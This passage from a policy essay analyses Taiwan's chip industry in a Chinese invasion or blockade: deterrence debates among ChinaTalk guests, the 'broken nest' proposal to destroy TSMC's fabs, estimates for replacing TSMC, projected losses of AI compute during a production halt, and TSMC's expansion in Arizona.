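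McKinney later argued that Taiwan could rebuild its constraints fairly cheaply. *Closing the Taiwan Strait Deterrence Gap*, a 2025 ChinaTalk article by McKinney, Oltman and Conception, proposes about $14.6 billion of drones, missiles, small attack boats and air defenses. In wargames that assumed limited outside help, a force like this stopped an invasion and in some runs destroyed up to 75 percent of China's amphibious ships. Ratner was more doubtful, saying in 2026 that Taiwan could never build a military able to fight China alone for an extended period. The wargames also did not test a blockade, in which short-range weapons would be less useful because China's ships could stay far offshore.

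### The cost of restraint

Harris told ChinaTalk that "there's always a cost of restraint as well as a cost of war". The cost of restraint is what Beijing believes it loses by not attacking. For decades Beijing could accept that loss, because it could hope for peaceful unification and no major power was moving to recognize Taiwan as an independent state. Harris feared this was changing. The more American leaders describe Taiwan as essential to the region's defense, the more Beijing may worry that the United States will eventually recognize Taiwan and bring it back under American protection. Chinese leaders might then decide to act before that happened, even if an invasion had become no easier.

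In the interview, McKinney and Harris applied this argument only to recognition, official visits and security ties, but it extends naturally to chips. When Lin tells Americans that they cannot win the AI race without Taiwan, he gives them a reason to defend the island, but he also gives Beijing a reason to think they will never let it go. His claim could therefore make both attacking and waiting look worse to Beijing.

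One weakness of the extension is that American interest in Taiwan's chips could fade as TSMC builds more fabs in Arizona, while recognition of Taiwan would be hard to reverse. If Beijing expects American dependence on Taiwan to decline, it has a reason to wait.

Schriver and McKinney also disagreed about whether symbolic support for Taiwan is useful. McKinney said most of it antagonizes China without helping Taiwan defend itself, and he wanted "substance, not symbolism". Schriver thought some symbols matter. He said that when Washington keeps quiet and avoids contact with Taiwan's president, the Chinese wonder whether Americans are willing to fight. Who is right depends largely on whether Beijing would see American silence as reassurance or as weakness, and neither man could prove his view.

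### A preemptive strike over AI

In 2025 Schneider asked Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, about two "odd theories" of how a war might start. One involved China's dependence on TSMC. The other was that a country might strike first if its rival was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

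In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz said it would be almost unprecedented for China to start a war over TSMC, and that China could try to copy the company or pressure Taiwan for better access without risking a war with the United States. Schneider objected that this was a straw man, because dependence on TSMC might make China less likely to attack. Horowitz accepted there was an argument for that, but expected broader social and political factors to decide the matter. Schneider agreed, and said that politics in China and Taiwan, and whether America or Japan seemed willing to fight, were "orders of magnitude more important".

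On AGI, Horowitz said that a Chinese strike on the United States would make sense only if three things were true:

- AGI is a finish line, so that whoever crosses it gains a sudden leap in capability.
- Coming second is worthless, because the winner's leap immediately cancels out everything its rivals have.
- The attacker can see its rival's progress well enough to know what to hit and when.

He doubted all three, though he said his views could change. He argued that a country with even a little doubt that AGI would neutralize its weapons, including its nuclear deterrent, would do better to try to catch up than to attack a nuclear power. Schneider mostly agreed, and pointed to how quickly DeepSeek had followed American companies. He found it easier to imagine a campaign of sabotage and assassinations like the one Israel had waged against Iran's nuclear program. Horowitz replied that AI companies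 were probably under constant cyberattack already, and that disabling one data center was unlikely to stop American AI.

That last reply is less reassuring about Taiwan, because Horowitz was discussing a strike on the United States, where AI companies can move work between many data centers. Thompson feared that China would hit TSMC. An attacker would not need to know which American company was ahead, because nearly all of them use TSMC's chips, and the locations of its main fabs are public. Destroying the fabs would leave American companies with the chips they already had, so it would be a poor way to stop a rival on the verge of AGI. It would make more sense for a Chinese government that expected a long race and thought it was losing.

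## What a war would do to the fabs and to the supply of AI chips

If China only wanted to deny TSMC's chips to the United States, it could bomb the fabs, but running them for its own benefit would be much harder.

### Why a captured fab would soon stop

Breckenfeld and Khan argued on ChinaTalk mainly that an occupied TSMC would lose many of the engineers it needs, both its own and ASML's. It would also need American equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* names three companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines have no good substitute. Some of these machines deposit extremely thin layers of material on silicon wafers, the disks from which manufacturers cut chips, and others find nanometer-scale defects. If Washington barred the three companies from supporting TSMC under Chinese control, the fabs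 could not maintain the machines they had, let alone keep up with competitors. They would also run short of imported materials such as photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that comes mostly from Japan.

How long a fab could keep running would depend on what it lost. Breckenfeld told ChinaTalk that fabs often have internal grids and some built-in resilience, but they use too much electricity to run for long without outside power. A fab that lost only its spare parts and service visits might keep running for weeks or months, but with falling yield. ASML could end production sooner. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan and had told Dutch officials it could.

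All this applies most strongly to leading-edge chips. TSMC also runs older fabs in Taiwan, and SMIC's engineers already know how to make similar chips. With enough time and spare parts, China might get some of those fabs working again. The gain would be modest, because China already makes many older chips.

### The broken nest proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that Taiwan should guarantee in advance that an invader would gain nothing. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They reasoned that even if nobody could stop an invasion, Taiwan and the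 United States could still make conquering the island not worthwhile.

The two governments would therefore plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, and Chinese fabs had made only 6 percent of the chips the country used in 2020. McKinney and Harris expected China's high-tech industries to halt during a major war and the economic damage to last for years afterwards. They thought this would frighten the Communist Party because it bases its right to rule on growth and stability.

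Chinese leaders might not believe the threat, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own best industry, possibly after it had already lost the battle. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would go off once the authorities had confirmed an invasion. They also wanted the United States to promise refuge to skilled chip workers and plan their evacuation. They cited Sweden as a precedent, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany attacked.

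An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm catastrophic. The trigger works best against an unmistakable invasion, but both Schriver and Miller thought a crisis was more likely to start some other way. Nobody would blow up TSMC just because China had begun inspecting ships or occupied an uninhabited island. The Swedish comparison is also imperfect because ore stays in the ground after someone wrecks the mine, whereas Taiwan would have to rebuild some of the most complicated factories in the world.

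McKinney and Harris's plan went beyond Taiwan's fabs to include guerrilla resistance, missile strikes on SMIC's Shanghai fab, and sanctions that would cut China off from other countries' chips. The United States might even signal that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. In return for Chinese restraint, Washington would assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris thought the punishments might be enough only if all were combined.

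When McKinney and Harris came on ChinaTalk in 2024, neither mentioned destroying fabs, and chips came up only as a reason for Chinese restraint. Breckenfeld had raised destruction on the show in 2022, but he meant what China could do to Taiwan's industry. Harris still believed in 2024 that Taiwan and its neighbors could deter Beijing with threats short of a world war. But the interview put much more weight on defeating an invasion than on making Taiwan less worth taking. McKinney said that if Taiwan turned its million or so former conscripts into a real reserve, a successful invasion would become impossible. That is far more optimistic than the 2021 article, though it depends on a reform that Taiwan had not carried out.

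### Why critics think the threat is unnecessary

The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that threatening to destroy the fabs would not deter Beijing, because China would attack only after accepting the economic costs. It also warns that such talk helps Chinese propaganda. Robert O'Brien, a former Trump national security adviser, had compared destroying the fabs to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why Washington claimed to want peace while secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Taiwanese people who believed there was such a plan might be less willing to fight alongside Americans.

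The article's main objection is that the United States could disable the fabs without explosives, by withholding equipment and support. Chen Ming-tong, director of Taiwan's intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, made much the same point in October 2022. He told legislators that nobody needed to blow up TSMC, because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. Chen had a political reason to play down a plan that would alarm voters and customers, but the engineering supports his claim.

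If the fabs would stop anyway, destroying them would add little to China's immediate losses. It would mainly hurt everyone else, because intact fabs might restart after a settlement. The best argument for destroying them is that Beijing could use a possible restart as leverage. It could offer to resume exports if Washington restored equipment support, and governments desperate for chips might press Washington to agree. Cutting off that support works only as long as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all maintain the cutoff. Even so, critics of destroying the fabs have the better case, because the threat would damage Taiwanese trust in peacetime for a benefit that would appear only if the cutoff failed.

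The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead of destroying the fabs. Losing the supply of chips for missiles would matter mainly in a long war, because chips take months to make. McKinney and Harris had already included an embargo, but in addition to destroying the fabs.

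### How long it would take to replace TSMC

ChinaTalk has published estimates that range from months to 15 years. They measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Breckenfeld, 2022 | How far behind other chipmakers would be without Taiwan's fabs or engineers | At least a decade |
| ChinaTalk's introduction, 2022 | How long world chip production would stay depressed without Taiwan's industry, and the cost of replacing it | Perhaps 15 years; trillions of dollars |
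| Stark, 2025 | Replicating all of TSMC after a sudden loss | 10 years; probably $500 billion |
| Intel executives, as McIntosh recalled in 2025 | Making a substantial portion of TSMC's output at Intel | Months |

Breckenfeld's ten-year estimate rests mostly on the time needed to relearn what TSMC keeps secret. He thought new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take a few years at best, and their operators would then have to acquire that knowledge before they could reach good yields. Stark's estimate, which he gave to ChinaTalk, was for replicating the whole company and its suppliers. He added that replicating TSMC gradually, while it is still running, is a different problem. His estimate doesn't mean the world would go ten years without advanced chips, since partial replacements would arrive earlier.

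The Intel executives were talking about part of TSMC's production, so their claim does not directly contradict Stark's. It is still hard to believe, because Kim said qualifying a graphics processor at a new fab takes two to three years. Months might be enough for a product a customer had already prepared for Intel's process. McIntosh was also recalling a private conversation from Pat Gelsinger's time as chief executive, when Intel was trying to win customers from TSMC.

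The 2022 introduction, by Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad, is the least reliable of the four. They predict that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s. Taiwan makes only about a fifth of all chips, so losing its output could not directly cut the total that far. The prediction makes more sense for the most advanced chips, but they give no calculation.

Stark's cost estimate is roughly plausible. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 American facilities, which is already more than half his figure, and those would not replace everything it has in Taiwan. Even with enough money, a new fab would need about five years before it could supply many AI processors, based on Breckenfeld's few years for construction and Kim's two or three years for qualification. Existing fabs in Arizona and South Korea could help sooner.

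Saving the engineers would probably shorten the delay more than anything else. McIntosh suggested offering American citizenship to TSMC employees above a certain rank so they could leave quickly in a crisis. McKinney and Harris also proposed evacuating engineers, but their plan included blowing up the fabs. Schneider replied to McIntosh that the Trump administration was doing the opposite by telling foreign students they would not be welcome after graduation.

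### What a halt would do to AI compute

Existing data centers would keep running if TSMC stopped production. "You only have the chips you already have," Breckenfeld said in 2022, and he expected cloud computing to stop growing. Khan pointed out that the pandemic shortages had mostly affected cheaper or specialized chips. A halt at TSMC would affect advanced chips of every kind, and no other company had spare capacity to make them.

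For AI, the loss would be large because the stock of compute is growing so fast. If the stock doubles every D months, it normally grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over T months. A complete halt of that length would therefore leave the world with 2^(−T/D) of the compute it would have had.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, publishes two figures that could serve as D. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of nine months for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. That figure covers new chips rather than the installed stock, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every 7.6 months. The table gives the results for both figures, along with a case in which a tenth of the expected new chips keep arriving.

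| Assumption | After a 12-month halt | After a 36-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every 9 months | 40% | 6% |
| Stock doubles every 7.6 months | 33% | 4% |
| Doubles every 9 months, but a tenth of new chips still arrive | 46% | 16% |

After three years without new chips, the world would have about a sixteenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. It would still have every chip it started with, provided none wore out. If production later resumed at its old level and growth rate, compute would follow its original path, three years late.

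The first two rows assume that nobody makes AI chips during the halt, which is too pessimistic, as the last row shows. The calculation also ignores finished chips waiting for installation and chips that fail, which would shift the result in opposite directions. The biggest assumption is that growth would have continued at the same rate for three years. Shortages of power, memory or money might have slowed it anyway. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is already slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. With a doubling time of 12 months, the world would have half the expected compute after one year and an eighth after three.

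Even a three-month halt in shipments of just one family of AI chips, Google's TPUs, would remove more compute from the supply than the largest known AI data center has. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, while that data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a halt in chip supply would leave it further behind its plans than the industry as a whole. But Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used by companies other than the leading ones. The leading companies could partly make up for the shortfall by renting or buying more of it, which would leave less for customers who could not pay as much. Better software would also let the leading companies do more with the same chips.

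A halt in production at TSMC would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI at first. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia chips provided over 60 percent of total AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest. All three companies rely on TSMC. SMIC, Huawei's supplier, could keep working through a war over Taiwan unless the United States and its allies cut off its supply of foreign parts.

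### What moving production to Arizona would change

TSMC first promised to invest $65 billion in the United States, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes the full $265 billion as planned investment in 12 fabs and packaging plants but gives no completion dates.

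TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the fab's first wafer for Blackwell, Nvidia's main AI processor at the time, but these wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Until enough packaging plants open elsewhere, losing Taiwan could delay even AI chips made in Arizona. The third row of the compute table may therefore be optimistic for a war in the next few years.

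Taiwan also has TSMC's newest technology. The company began mass production of 2-nanometer chips there in late 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said earlier that year that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. The latest $100 billion could raise that share, depending on how much TSMC builds in Taiwan meanwhile.

Suppliers would have to move too. In 2022 Schneider observed that TSMC's suppliers were not building new factories in Arizona. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal meant to fix this. The Department of Commerce lists $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to America.

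All this makes the United States safer if Taiwan's fabs stop, but it also gives Americans less reason to prevent a war. Schneider saw this as a contradiction in American policy, though he found some resilience reassuring even if it weakened the shield.

Reshoring chip production could make the United States either less or more likely to defend Taiwan. A president with plenty of chips from Arizona would have less to gain by defending the island, but would also be less afraid of the chip shortage that Miller thought could keep Washington out of a crisis. Reshoring would hurt Taiwan most if chips were the main reason Americans would fight, but the arguments Americans make about defending Taiwan suggest that chips are not the main reason.

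Many Taiwanese saw the March 2025 TSMC deal as a straightforward loss. ChinaTalk's *Taiwan on Trump-Zelenskyy, Getting Nukes, TSMC Deal* appeared just after Trump's public quarrel with Ukraine's president, and it quotes Facebook comments collected by the writer Angela Oung. One commenter renamed the company "ASMC", for American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Another complained that the government was handing over the silicon shield "without a whimper". In a popular Threads post, a user listed everything Taiwan had done at Washington's request, from buying weapons to giving up TSMC, and asked whether Taiwan would still end up without a security guarantee. These were selected comments from an angry week, so they do not show what most Taiwanese thought.

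In ChinaTalk's roundup, Gu Shu-ren, an editor at the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth*, argued that America has protected or abandoned Taiwan according to its strategic value. The Korean War made the island valuable in 1950, and it lost that value in the 1970s when Washington wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. Gu concluded that Taiwan must keep the United States dependent on its advanced chips. But Taiwan could do little to prevent the change in American priorities in the 1970s, and a similar change could undermine this strategy.
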